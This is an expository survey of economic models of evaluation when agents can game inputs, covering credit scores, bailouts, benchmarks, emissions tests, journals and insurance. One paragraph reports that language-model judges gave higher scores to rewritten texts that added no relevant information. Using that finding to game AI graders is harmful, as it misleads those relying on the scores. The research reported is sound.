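Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, found a rule of this kind in a different setting. A planner has a limited number of identical items, such as college places, and wants to give them to the most deserving applicants while also taking the applicants' costs into account. Applicants can exaggerate how deserving they are, at the same cost per unit for everybody. When the number of places grows in proportion to the number of applicants, the best rule partly randomises among applicants near the cutoff, so that nobody there gains from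 exaggerating a little, and ranks applicants strictly further away. Because the cost is the same for everybody, the model has no muddling, so the result does not establish the best nonlinear rule for Frankel and Kartik's evaluator. It does show that flattening may be needed only over part of the range. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, go further and look for the best rules under which nobody misrepresents their characteristics at all.

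Frankel and Kartik give an example outside their main model, using a score with a maximum, to show that flattening can help even when everyone has the same gaming ability. Each agent is either good (η = 1) or bad (η = 0) and shows either a high or a low score. Good agents always show the high score. Bad agents can also show it, all at the same cost c. A share π of agents are good, and c < π.

Suppose half of the agents are good and c is 0.4. A naive evaluator gives a decision of 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. Every bad agent fakes the high score, and the average squared error is 0.5. At the fixed point, the evaluator knows that everyone shows the high score and gives everyone 0.5. A low score would still lead to a decision of 0, so bad agents still fake, but the average squared error falls to 0.25.

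The commitment rule sets the decision at 0.7 for a high score and 0.3 for a low one, a gap of exactly 0.4. At this gap, faking brings no net gain, so bad agents have no reason to do it. The evaluator learns exactly who is good but has promised not to act fully on that information. The average squared error is 0.09, all of it misallocation. That is 64% less than at the fixed point, a far larger improvement than in the worked example.

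A small cut in the gap, such as from 0.5 to 0.45, leaves every bad agent faking in this example, because they all stop at the same lower gap. Frankel and Kartik note that the benefit would come more gradually if the cost of faking varied between agents.

### Governments that read market prices

A similar argument applies to policymakers who use share prices to decide whether to rescue a firm. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, give the example of Citigroup, whose shares fell from about $13.99 on 3 November 2008 to $3.77 on 21 November. An official report on the American bailout programme cited this fall when describing the decision to give the bank extraordinary assistance. Share prices combine what many investors know, but they also depend on what investors expect the government to do.

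Bond and Goldstein had set out the mechanism in a working paper, *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (2011). Each speculator has some private information about how well a firm is doing. Speculators dislike risk, so they trade less on this information when the shares' value is more uncertain. The government sees the share price and also has its own information, from bank supervisors for example. It supports the firm if the firm seems weak, which Bond and Goldstein call a corrective action.

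If the government relies on its own information, its support tends to arrive when the firm is doing badly, which makes the shares less risky. Speculators then trade more heavily on what they know, and the price becomes more informative. If the government relies on the price instead, speculators can work out from the price how much support to expect, so the support no longer reduces the uncertainty that remains. They trade less on their information, and the price becomes less informative.

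Bond and Goldstein conclude that a government should commit to giving the price somewhat less weight, and its own information somewhat more, than would be best after the fact. Their reasoning is the same as for a small cut in the lender's weight. A small shift away from the best use of the available information causes only a second-order loss, but produces a first-order improvement in the price's informativeness. They don't establish how large the shift should be, but they rule out ignoring the price entirely, because a more informative price is of no value to a government that doesn't use it.

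The commitment is hard to verify because only the government sees its own information. Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing a policymaker who is overconfident about that information, and who would therefore give the price too little weight without having to promise anything.

Borrowers alter their utilisation, but nobody in this model manipulates anything. The price becomes less informative because speculators trade less. Whether the government should commit to giving the price less weight than would be best after the fact also depends on the policy. For corrective actions, it should do so when the intervention is mild, although in Bond and Goldstein's calculations that includes rules under which the government offsets at least 30% of a shortfall in the firm's expected cash flow. If the government closes weak banks, acting on its own information makes the shares riskier and discourages trading,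 so it should commit to giving the price more weight than would be best after the fact.

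## Scores that combine several manipulable features

A lender who can see a borrower's data can go back on a promise to rely less on it. The promise is easier to keep if the lender never sees the individual features. Many lenders instead rely on a credit score, which combines several features into one number. Credit bureaus calculate the score by applying Fair Isaac's formula to the data they collect. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (*American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, 2025), Ball treats the scorer as a single intermediary and shows that the intermediary can make lenders' decisions more accurate, even if lenders remain free to use the score however they like.

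In this model, an intermediary and a receiver split the evaluator's role. The intermediary sees the features and commits to a formula for the score. The receiver, such as a lender, sees only the score and makes the decision. Both want the decision to match the agent's quality, θ, which is correlated with the natural actions. The agent has a separate gaming ability for each feature. As in the one-feature model, the agent moves each feature by the gaming ability for that feature times the feature's weight in the decision.

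### Signalling, scoring and screening

Ball compares three levels of commitment. Under signalling, the receiver sees every feature without an intermediary and makes the best use of them, so the weights form a fixed-point rule. Under scoring, an intermediary commits to a formula and the receiver makes the best use of the resulting score. Under screening, the receiver sees every feature and commits to a decision rule in advance, which gives the commitment rule.

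The receiver's freedom limits what the intermediary can do under scoring. A receiver will take a score s at face value only if the agents who get that score have, on average, a quality of s. Ball calls this condition obedience. For linear scores it means that a regression of quality on the score has a slope of 1, or

Var(s) = Cov(s, θ)

with the constant set to be right on average. If the slope were 1.1, the receiver would stretch differences between scores by 10%, and agents would expect this when they decided how much to game. The intermediary loses nothing by considering only obedient scores, because it can do any stretching itself.

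Signalling imposes a stricter condition, because each weight must match its own regression coefficient. With one feature, the two conditions are equivalent, and the intermediary can't help because the receiver can work out the feature from the score and undo any change in its weight.

Ball proves that signalling has exactly one linear equilibrium (Theorem 1). Frankel and Kartik found that there can be several when natural action and gaming ability are correlated, but Ball assumes that gaming abilities are uncorrelated with natural actions and with quality. Ball also assumes that an agent who is good at gaming one feature is, if anything, better than average at gaming the others.

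### A two-feature example

Suppose quality is the sum of two independent traits, θ = η₁ + η₂, each with a variance of 1. Agents can game the feature that measures η₁, and their gaming ability has a variance of 1. Nobody can game the feature that measures η₂. With m = 1, the features are

x₁ = η₁ + β₁γ₁ and x₂ = η₂

If the constant is right on average, the expected squared error is

L = (1 − β₁)² + β₁⁴ + (1 − β₂)²

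Under both signalling and screening, β₂ = 1, because x₂ reveals η₂ exactly and nobody can manipulate it. The remaining problem is the one-feature example from the previous section, so β₁ ≈ 0.68 with an error of 0.318 under signalling, and β₁ ≈ 0.59 with an error of 0.289 under screening.

Under scoring, the weights must also satisfy obedience. The variance of the score is β₁² + β₁⁴ + β₂², and its covariance with quality is β₁ + β₂, so

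β₁² + β₁⁴ + β₂² = β₁ + β₂

The error is Var(θ) − 2Cov(s, θ) + Var(s). Since Var(θ) is 2 and the other two quantities are equal, this simplifies to

L = 2 − (β₁ + β₂)

The intermediary therefore wants the largest total weight that obedience allows. At the best point, a small increase in either weight must add the same amount to the variance of the score. Otherwise the intermediary could move weight from one feature to the other and make room for a higher total. Setting the two derivatives equal gives 2β₁ + 4β₁³ = 2β₂, or

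β₂ = β₁ + 2β₁³

Substituting this into the obedience condition gives β₁ ≈ 0.616 and β₂ ≈ 1.085. The total is 1.701, so the error is 0.299.

| Arrangement | Weight on x₁ | Best weight on x₁ after the fact | Weight on x₂ | Best weight on x₂ after the fact | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.318 |
| Scoring | 0.62 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.299 |
| Screening | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.289 |

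Scoring achieves about two-thirds of the improvement that full commitment would bring. It cuts the signalling error by about 6%, against 9% under screening.

### Why the other feature gets extra weight

Suppose the intermediary used the screening weights, 0.59 and 1. If agents responded to those weights, an agent who scored one point above average would be about 1.08 points above average in quality. The receiver would therefore scale up differences in the score, and agents who foresaw this would game more. The receiver's and agents' responses are consistent when the receiver multiplies those differences by about 1.07. The effective weights are then 0.63 and 1.07, so x₂ is unintentionally overweighted. The error is about 0.300, slightly larger than with the best score.

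A receiver who sees only the score can rescale it but can't change the relative weights of the features. For example, one borrower is 1.76 points above average on x₁ and average on x₂, and another is average on x₁ and 1 point above average on x₂. Under the best scoring rule, both score about 1.08 points above average. A lender who saw the features would estimate their quality at 1.28 and 1.00 points above average. A lender who sees only the score knows that x₁ is underweighted but can't tell the two borrowers apart, so its best estimate for both is 1.08.

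The benefit therefore depends on the lender not seeing the individual features. If the lender could also get the full credit report, it could restore the weight on x₁. Borrowers would expect this, and the outcome would return to the signalling outcome.

### Which feature to underweight

According to Ball's Theorem 2, scoring is strictly better than signalling unless gaming makes every feature less informative by the same factor. This happens, for example, when there are two features that are equally accurate and equally open to gaming. In that case, the intermediary has no reason to change the balance between features.

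Theorem 3 covers the case in which each natural action equals quality plus an error, and the errors are uncorrelated. Write σε for the standard deviation of a feature's error and σγ for that of the gaming ability on that feature. The ratio

τ = σε³/σγ

decides the order. The lower a feature's τ, the lower its weight compared with the weight that would be best after the fact. If every feature has the same τ, the best score uses the signalling weights. Otherwise it underweights at least one feature and overweights at least one other.

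A feature has a low τ if agents differ widely in their ability to game it. More surprisingly, it also has a low τ if it is naturally accurate. An inaccurate feature gets little weight to begin with, so agents have little reason to game it, and the intermediary gains little by discouraging them further.

For example, suppose quality has a variance of 1. Error and gaming ability both have a standard deviation of 1 for feature A, while for feature B their standard deviations are 2 and 4. Although gaming ability varies four times as much on B, τ is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the best score underweights A and overweights B compared with the weights that would be best after the fact. A gets a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.41, and B gets 0.12 instead of 0.11.

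Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy on unmanipulated data is also a poor guide to robustness in automatic grading of text. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but rewriting that added no relevant information raised the scores they gave in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The same rewriting never significantly raised two measures of the information a text shares with a reference text.

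### Commitment and the amount of gaming

Theorem 4 ranks the arrangements by how much variance gaming adds to decisions. This variance is highest under the naive rule, lower under signalling, the same or lower under scoring, and lowest under screening. The theorem assumes that gaming ability varies separately on every feature, so it doesn't formally cover a feature that nobody can game. The same order holds in the two-feature example, where the variance from gaming, β₁⁴, is 1 under the naive rule, 0.22 under signalling, 0.14 under scoring and 0.12 under screening.

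Ball's proof explains most of this order by how much the variance from gaming counts in each case. The naive rule minimises the error with that variance ignored. The signalling weights are those that would minimise the error if the variance counted half. The screening rule minimises the error with the variance counted in full, and the scoring rule does the same subject to the obedience constraint.

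When the features have uncorrelated errors, every weight is lower under screening than under scoring (Theorem 5). Screening underweights at least one feature and need not overweight any, because nobody will reinterpret the decision. The average decision is the same in both cases, but agents spend less on gaming under screening, so as a group they are better off. Agents with high gaming ability may still prefer scoring.

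Under the best linear score, greater variation in people's ability to game a feature never improves accuracy. Without commitment, it can, even though some people can then game the feature more easily. Ball gives an example with two features whose errors are correlated, in which agents become more varied in their ability to game one of them. The receiver then relies slightly less on both features, and the expected squared error falls slightly, from 4.3167 to 4.3165.

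### Limits of the model

Ball considers only linear scores. Adding random noise doesn't help as long as the expected score is linear and agents care only about the average decision. But a nonlinear rule can do better than the best linear screening rule if gaming ability varies enough. In Ball's example, the receiver accepts only two exact values of a feature and punishes every other value with a very low decision. An agent's choice between the two values then reveals something about the natural action. Ball considers this rule unrealistic, since agents would need perfect control over the feature and would have to take part whatever the terms. Ball also proves in the online appendix that, without commitment, no signalling equilibrium, linear or not, is fully informative if gaming ability varies separately on every feature.

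The results also depend on the traits having a joint elliptical distribution, which guarantees that a linear regression gives the best prediction of quality. With other distributions, the receiver might want to respond nonlinearly to a linear score, and the simple obedience condition would no longer be enough.

The most important assumption for real scoring companies may be that the intermediary wants what the receiver wants. Ball justifies it by imagining a monopolist that sells scores and keeps a fixed share of the value they create for the receiver. A company that earned money by selling borrowers advice on raising their scores would have other motives. Ball also leaves open whether any of the benefit would survive competition between intermediaries. A lender choosing between two scores for the same borrower would prefer the more accurate one, and underweighting makes a score less accurate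 when borrowers' behaviour is held fixed.

### Scores that overweight the distant past

Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, found a similar distortion in scores that combine purchases made at different times. A consumer buys from one firm after another. Each firm sees a score that adds up noisy records of past purchases, with less weight on older ones, and uses it to estimate how much the consumer is willing to pay. A higher score leads to a higher price, so the consumer buys less to keep the score low.

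Consumers with a high willingness to pay have the strongest incentive to buy less. This makes their purchases more like everyone else's, so the records are less informative. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because others will use their present behaviour to set worse terms for them later.

Firms can reduce the effect by committing to a score with a longer memory than is statistically best. *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas 2017, an early draft) models a score in which the weight on a purchase declines exponentially with time. One rate of decline makes the score as useful as the full purchase history. If the weights decline slightly more slowly than this, the firms lose only a second-order amount of precision from combining the records badly, while consumers reveal more through their purchases. The same argument applies to a small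 cut in the weight on a single feature.

Liberty Street Economics' *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a blog post by the same two economists, explains why consumers reveal more when a score overweights the past. Such a score is less closely related to what the consumer would pay now, so firms react to it less at first, and consumers have less incentive to hold back. As in Ball's model, each firm sees only the score and can't restore the proper weight on recent purchases.

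In Ball's model, information is lost because people differ in their ability to game the score. In Bonatti and Cisternas's model, it is lost even without such differences, because purchase records are noisy and the incentive to buy less depends on the trait that firms want to learn. Their firms also want profit rather than accuracy. In the 2017 draft, firms facing consumers with a very high average willingness to pay would prefer to have no information, because consumers would then stop holding back on purchases.

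Hiding the score from consumers is different from hiding the purchase history from firms. If consumers can't see their scores, they take a high price as a sign that prices will stay high. They then expect to buy little in future, so they have less reason to cut their purchases now to earn a discount. This makes their demand less sensitive to price, and firms charge more.

### Financial benchmarks

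Financial benchmarks also combine many data points that people can manipulate. A benchmark is a published price or interest rate that contracts refer to, and its administrator often calculates it from recent transactions. A bank that holds large contracts tied to the benchmark can gain by trading at an artificial price, because it may make more on the contracts than it loses on the trade. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, look for the linear combination of transaction prices that best estimates the true market value.

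Ball classifies benchmark design as a screening problem. The administrator commits to a formula, and contracts pay out on the published figure, so no receiver can rescale it. Traders' private gains from moving the benchmark play much the same role as gaming ability.

Duffie and Dworczak described their main results in *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014). Larger transactions should get more weight in a benchmark, even if their prices are no more accurate than those of small ones. Very small transactions should get almost none, because distorting their prices costs little. The article cites a reported strategy in which oil traders sell a small amount at a loss to push down the published price, then buy shiploads at that price. The weight should level off for large transactions, since a trader willing to distort a very large trade probably has an unusually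 strong motive.

The best formula still leaves some manipulation. A formula that removes every incentive to manipulate often doesn't exist, and where one does, it uses the honest transactions so poorly that the benchmark becomes less accurate overall. The evaluator in Frankel and Kartik's model likewise accepts some gaming rather than ignoring the feature.

If a transaction's weight levels off as its size grows, a trader can get more total weight by splitting one large transaction into several smaller ones. Duffie and Dworczak showed in a working paper that if the administrator can't detect or deter this, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the volume-weighted average price. It weights each price in proportion to the size of the trade, so splitting a trade doesn't change its total weight.

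These results leave out rules that discard extreme prices. *Optimal Benchmark Design* (2025) considers such rules and finds that the best one depends on the kind of cost manipulators face. When the cost rises with the size of the distortion, the benchmark should be an average that gives more weight to prices that are more expensive to distort. When manipulating a price also carries a significant fixed cost, the administrator should drop the highest and lowest prices before averaging, and drop more of them as the fixed cost becomes more important.

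## Designing a test whose input can be falsified

A regulator that runs its own test can choose what the test reveals and how to use the result, but those being tested may falsify the input. Some car manufacturers, for example, have programmed their cars with defeat devices, which reduce emissions during a test but not on the road. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for a regulator that knows manufacturers can do this.

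In their model, each agent has a state, s, a number equal to the evaluator's gain from approving that agent. For a car, s could be how far its true emissions are below the legal limit. The evaluator wants to approve compliant agents, whose state is 0 or more, and reject the others. Every agent values approval at 1. An agent can falsify its state so that the test measures t instead of s, at a cost that rises with the distance between t and s. The evaluator can't see the falsification, but it chooses the test in advance and can make the result partly random.

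All agents face the same costs, so there is no muddling. Falsification can still do harm because the decision is yes or no, and agents on both sides of the limit may falsify their data to reach the same passing figure. Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that one large falsification never costs more than two smaller ones covering the same distance. A constant cost per unit of distance satisfies this assumption, but Frankel and Kartik's quadratic cost does not.

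### A pass mark above the limit

An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) gives an example. Half of the agents have a state of −3, a quarter have 1 and a quarter have 3. Falsification costs one-fifth of the distance between the true state and the one shown. If the evaluator approves anyone who shows at least 0, an agent at −3 can show 1 at a cost of 0.8. Approval is worth more than that, so everyone passes, and the evaluator loses an average of 0.5 per agent.

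Now suppose the pass mark is 3. An agent at −3 would face a falsification cost of 1.2 to reach it, so it doesn't try. An agent at 1 faces a cost of 0.4 and passes. The evaluator approves all the compliant agents and nobody else. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it gets compliant agents approved without helping the others. They call the higher pass mark the operational standard, to distinguish it from the true standard of 0.

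Economists often simplify such problems with the revelation principle, which says that any outcome reached through lying can also be reached by a rule under which everyone tells the truth. The principle fails here because the truthful version of this test would approve anyone who shows 1 or 3, and agents at −3 would then falsify to 1. The distance to 3 deters them, and compliant agents at 1 have to cover part of that distance too.

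### Approving some agents below the limit

Raising the pass mark isn't enough when the cost of falsification is low and there is a limit to how good a state can be. Suppose states are spread evenly between −3 and 2, agents can falsify only upwards, and presenting state s as t costs k(t − s), where k is the cost per unit. An evaluator who knew every state would gain 0.4 per agent on average.

With k = 1, a pass mark of 1 achieves this. Agents below 0 would lose more by falsifying to 1 than they would gain from approval, and those between 0 and 1 falsify to 1.

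With k = 0.4, even the highest possible pass mark, 2, costs an agent at 0 only 0.8 to reach. If the evaluator approved everyone who showed 2 and nobody else, all agents from −0.5 upwards would pass. To stop those below 0 from falsifying, the evaluator has to give them something for staying honest. An agent at s who falsifies to 2 has a net gain of

1 − 0.4(2 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s

The evaluator can therefore approve agents who show a state between −0.5 and 0 with this probability. An agent at −0.25, for example, has a 10% chance of approval if it stays honest. Falsifying would bring certain approval at a cost of 0.9, which leaves the agent no better off. The evaluator now approves agents just below the limit 20% of the time instead of always, and its loss compared with full information falls from 0.025 to 0.002.

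Compliant agents below 2 still falsify to 2. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that indifferent agents do what suits the evaluator, but the evaluator can also give compliant agents a strict reason to falsify by making approval less likely for anyone who shows a state between 0 and 2.

With k = 0.2, the same method would give nearly every agent some chance of approval, including those close to −3. The evaluator does better by approving only 80% of the agents who show 2. This makes falsification less attractive, so the evaluator can reject everyone below −2. A cap above 80% would raise the chance of approval equally for everyone between −2 and 2, which gains nothing because their average state is zero, and would also let in some agents below −2.

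| Cost per unit, k | Pass mark | Compliant agents approved | Agents just below 0 approved | Evaluator's average gain | Average spent on falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.400 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 100% | 20% | 0.398 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 80% | 40% | 0.267 | 0.08 |

The evaluator always prefers falsification to be more expensive, at least until the evaluator reaches the full-information outcome. Agents can gain or lose when falsification becomes more expensive. After subtracting what they spend on it, their average gain is 0.30 when k is 1, 0.25 when k is 0.4 and 0.32 when k is 0.2.

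### Random approval and wasted effort

The main objection to these tests is that a regulator would have to approve some failing cars at random and rely on the makers of good cars to cheat. The tests can also be very wasteful. With k = 0.5 in the example above, the evaluator gets every decision right, but compliant agents spend half of what approval is worth to them on falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this share can exceed half when the cost of falsification levels off with distance.

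In the 2021 version, Skreta and Perez-Richet also consider that cheating may harm society as well as the cheats, so they look for the best test that gives nobody a reason to falsify. In the example with three states, this test always approves agents who show 3, approves 80% of those who show 1 and rejects those who show −3. An agent at −3 would have to spend 0.8 for an 80% chance of approval, so it stays honest. The evaluator's average gain falls from 1 to 0.95 because the test rejects some compliant agents. The agents' average gain, after costs, rises from 0.40 to 0.45. An evaluator who cared about both sides' gains equally would be indifferent between the two tests here.

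Even with the waste removed, random approval makes decisions more accurate unless falsification is expensive, in which case a plain pass mark above the limit is enough. With k = 0.2, for example, a plain pass mark of 2 would be useless because every agent would find it worthwhile to reach it. Researchers have also studied lotteries in strategic classification.

Even when approval is random, the regulator has no reason to disobey the test's recommendation if that is all it sees, because the agents recommended for approval are worth approving on average. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that a promise to follow the recommendation would add nothing. The regulator must not see the underlying measurement, however, because it would want to reject a car that it knew had measured −0.25. Lenders in Ball's model are similarly easier to hold to a rule when they see only the score.

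### When the evaluator can detect falsification

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider overt falsification, in which the evaluator learns how much an agent has falsified but not which results are false. If the evaluator could commit to rejecting any agent who falsifies, it would get every decision right. Without that commitment, it can still design the test so that falsification lowers the value of some results.

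Imagine a manufacturer with 210 car models, of which 63 comply and 147 don't. The regulator gains 1 from approving a compliant model and loses 1 from approving a noncompliant one. Falsification is free. With an accurate pass/fail test, the manufacturer would rig 63 of the noncompliant models to pass. Half of the passing models would then be compliant, so the regulator would be willing to approve them all but would gain nothing on balance.

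Now add a borderline grade. Compliant models pass two-thirds of the time and are borderline otherwise. The other models are borderline one-seventh of the time and fail otherwise. Without rigging, the typical result is:

| | Pass | Borderline | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant models | 42 | 21 | 0 |
| Other models | 0 | 21 | 126 |

The regulator approves the borderline models because they are worth exactly as much as they cost, so the manufacturer gets 84 approvals. If the manufacturer rigs any bad models, more of them become borderline. A borderline model is then more likely to be bad than good, so the regulator rejects all 42. The manufacturer could still rig 63 bad models, of which 42 would pass, but this would only replace the approvals it had lost.

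The regulator gains 42, two-thirds of the 63 it would gain with full information. If it couldn't detect free falsification, it would learn nothing from any test. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test with detection uses a continuous range of passing grades. With two states, that test delivers at least half of the full-information gain, and in this example it delivers about 76%. By their calculations, a test with three grades always achieves at least 80% of the best test's gain.

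Detection can also be combined with productive falsification. In the k = 0.2 example, a test with three grades can bring the evaluator's average gain arbitrarily close to 0.347, compared with 0.267 when falsification is covert. It approves all compliant agents and about 13% of those between −2 and 0. These results assume perfect detection. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect imperfect detection to help too, but they don't model it.

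### Committing to a standard of evidence

Many evaluators can't redesign the test. A college that uses the SAT, for example, can choose only the score it requires. Chance also affects scores, so an agent can't be sure of passing no matter how much it manipulates.

Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda show that a college in this position should commit to a higher cutoff than it would choose after seeing the scores. In their example, abilities are spread evenly between −½ and ½, and the college wants to admit candidates with ability above 0. Raising the expected score by e lowers a candidate's payoff by 8e², and chance can move the score by up to ¼ either way. Commitment raises the cutoff from 1/12 to 1/6 and lowers the share admitted from 58.3% to exactly half, the same share as if nobody could manipulate their score.

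To keep its commitment, the college has to reject some candidates it would like to admit, since a candidate who scores just under 1/6 has an expected ability of about 1/12. The higher cutoff doesn't reduce total manipulation, but more of it comes from candidates who deserve a place, because candidates near the cutoff manipulate most. This resembles productive falsification, but the college would still prefer a test that nobody could manipulate.

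A higher standard isn't always better. In *Testing under information manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023) study an employer who faces fit and unfit candidates. They call a standard harsh if it is higher than would be best given how candidates have already prepared, and soft if it is lower.

Their argument depends on how preparation varies with the standard. Nobody prepares for a test that everyone passes or everyone fails, so candidates prepare most at some standard in between. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and a candidate passes a standard of S with probability

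(1 − S)(1 + θS)

where θ is the candidate's readiness. Unfit candidates start at θ = 0 and can raise it at a cost of θ²/2. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives θ = S(1 − S), which is highest when S is ½. Suppose that fit candidates have a readiness of ⅔ and don't prepare.

If 60% of candidates are fit, the employer's best standard is 0.16, although 0.21 would be better once candidates had prepared. Setting the standard lower moves it further from ½, which discourages unfit candidates from preparing. If only 40% are fit, the best standard is 0.96, higher than the 0.91 that would be best once candidates had prepared, because in this case a higher standard discourages preparation.

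The pattern reverses when preparation by fit candidates matters more. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun give the example of qualifying exams in graduate schools, where strong students can improve a lot by studying and weak students can't. The school wants strong students to prepare because this makes them easier to recognise. It should move the standard towards the level that encourages the most preparation, so the standard should be harsh when most students are strong and soft when most are weak.

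A soft standard can benefit both sides compared with no commitment, since candidates face an easier test and the evaluator makes better decisions. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun find that the evaluator can do better still by offering candidates who admit they are unfit some chance of acceptance without a test. These candidates don't have to prepare, so they will settle for a smaller chance of acceptance than the test would have given them. Random approval thus reduces wasted effort, and payments that depend on reports can serve a similar purpose where the evaluator can use them.

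### Publishing research that can be manipulated

Academic journals face this problem when researchers can choose which results to report. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model a journal that wants to publish surprising findings because they change readers' decisions most. Each publication also takes up some of readers' limited attention, which the journal weighs against that benefit. A researcher sees the true estimate and can inflate it. Each unit of inflation lowers the researcher's payoff by c, and publication raises it by 1.

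If researchers couldn't manipulate their results, the journal would publish every result above some cutoff. When they can, the best rule has a higher cutoff, and the chance of publication falls gradually to zero below it. The chance falls by c for each unit, which equals the cost of inflating the result by that much, so researchers gain nothing by inflating.

Suppose c is 1, the cutoff without manipulation would be 2, and the best cutoff with manipulation is 2.4. Researchers with results between 2 and 2.4 inflate them to 2.4 and get published. The journal wants this, because the findings deserve attention and the exaggeration is small. Results between 1.4 and 2 aren't surprising enough to deserve publication, but the journal gives them some chance of being published without inflation, which keeps researchers from inflating them.

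A journal could remove the incentive to manipulate by accepting papers based on their design, before the results are known. Jagadeesan and Viviano object that the journal would then publish many findings that don't change anyone's decisions.

They also ask whether a journal should insist on experiments with a pre-analysis plan, which commits researchers to their methods in advance, or accept observational studies that are equally precise but open to manipulation. If experiments are cheap to run, the journal should insist on them. If they are expensive, researchers will run them only if the chance of publication is high, so the journal has to publish more unsurprising results.

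Deterring manipulation can then do more harm than good. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the journal should prefer the manipulable studies whenever the loss caused by the researchers' costs exceeds 1/c², where c is the cost of inflating a result by one unit divided by the value of publication. This threshold is 0.25 if that cost is twice the value of publication, and 4 if it is half. The case for tolerating manipulation is therefore strongest when manipulation is already fairly costly.

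The model assumes that readers take published results at face value. Readers who expected some inflation could adjust for it, which might change the best rule. The model also assumes that observational studies cost researchers nothing beyond the manipulation itself.

### Several tests in sequence

An agent who must pass several tests may be able to change its data between them. Banks in Europe report their leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) every quarter and their liquidity ratio (liquid assets divided by expected cash outflows) every month. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes banks that reduced their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter, which improved their leverage ratio, and then built them up again. The European Central Bank responded by raising the leverage requirement for six banks.

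In Qiu and Shan's model, an agent must pass two tests and can alter its attributes before each one. Each change lowers the agent's payoff by the distance moved, and passing both tests raises it by 1. The evaluator wants to pass as many qualified agents as possible without passing any unqualified ones.

Qiu and Shan prove that an evaluator can always do at least as well by giving tests in a fixed, known order, and making them stricter than the true requirements, as by randomizing the order. Under a random order, agents don't know which test comes first, so they can't adjust to each in turn and have to satisfy both at once. This limits manipulation, but it also makes it harder for qualified agents to pass.

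Attributes in this model have no upper limit, so the evaluator can always set the tests high enough to keep out unqualified agents without approving anyone at random. But strict tests also exclude some qualified agents. If the evaluator raises both requirements by 1, a bank that only just met the original ones would have to spend everything that passing is worth to reach one of the new standards, and would have nothing left to reach the other.

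The evaluator can solve this problem by offering a choice. Qiu and Shan construct two sequences of tests. Each excludes every unqualified agent, and every qualified agent can pass at least one. Agents say in advance which sequence they want, perhaps through a chatbot. An unqualified agent gains nothing by lying at this stage, because it would fail either sequence. The evaluator makes no mistakes, but some qualified agents still have to alter their attributes to pass, which is wasteful.

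## Contracts and payments when reports can be falsified at a cost

A regulator can only approve or reject a car, but an insurer or employer can also choose how much to pay. They can make false reports less profitable by making the payment depend less on what is reported. Economists worked on this problem long before they studied falsified tests. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) divides the research on insurance into two approaches: costly state verification, where the insurer can pay to check a claim, and costly state falsification, where the policyholder spends money or effort to make a false claim look genuine.

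### How steeply payments can rise

In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied the second approach as a problem of sharing risk. Suppose a farmer's income varies from year to year, and the farmer dislikes the risk. An insurer would like to pay the farmer in bad years and collect in good ones, but only the farmer sees the true income. The farmer can hide some of it, for example by keeping false accounts, at a cost of c for each dollar hidden.

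Write w for the true income and t(w) for the payment the farmer receives after reporting it, which is negative when the farmer pays the insurer. The farmer gains nothing by reporting some other income w′ if

t(w′) − t(w) ≤ c·|w′ − w|

The payment can therefore change by at most c for each dollar of reported income, because if it changed faster, the farmer would gain by lying. When income falls by a dollar, insurance can replace at most c of that dollar, and the farmer bears the rest.

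Suppose the farmer's income is $60,000 or $100,000 with equal probability. Under full insurance, the farmer would pay $20,000 in good years and receive $20,000 in bad ones, ending up with $80,000 every year. But reporting a bad year in a good one would then gain the farmer $40,000, and with c = 0.25, hiding $40,000 of income costs $10,000. To keep the farmer honest, the insurer must limit the difference between the two payments to $10,000. The farmer then pays $5,000 in good years and receives $5,000 in bad ones, which leaves $95,000 or $65,000. Full insurance is possible only if hiding a dollar costs at least a dollar.

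The limit takes a different form when a lie costs the same whatever its size. Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, point out that small lies then don't constrain the best contract. If every false report costs the farmer $10,000, the insurer can fully cover a fall in income from $80,000 to $70,000. But it can't pay more than $10,000 for incomes below $70,000, because a farmer who earned $80,000 would then gain from a large lie.

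Creditors of a bankrupt firm face similar incentives. Suppose the firm has $100 left and two creditors each have a true claim of $100. If the court divides the money in proportion to claims, each gets $50. A creditor who claimed $150 would get $60, so the false claim is worthwhile if the supporting documents cost less than $10. If the court instead splits the money equally, up to the amount of each claim, the creditor gains nothing by claiming $150. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) works out which division rules lead claimants to report truthfully when supporting a claim is costly.

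### When the best contract involves no falsification

When each dollar of falsification costs the same, some contract that keeps everyone honest insures at least as well as any steeper contract that leads to lying. This needs an argument, because keeping everyone honest doesn't automatically make a contract the best one. Lauzier (2024), in *Insurance design and arson-type risks*, gives a short one for policyholders who can destroy their own property, using the example of a cyclist who might take a sledgehammer to a damaged bicycle before filing a claim.

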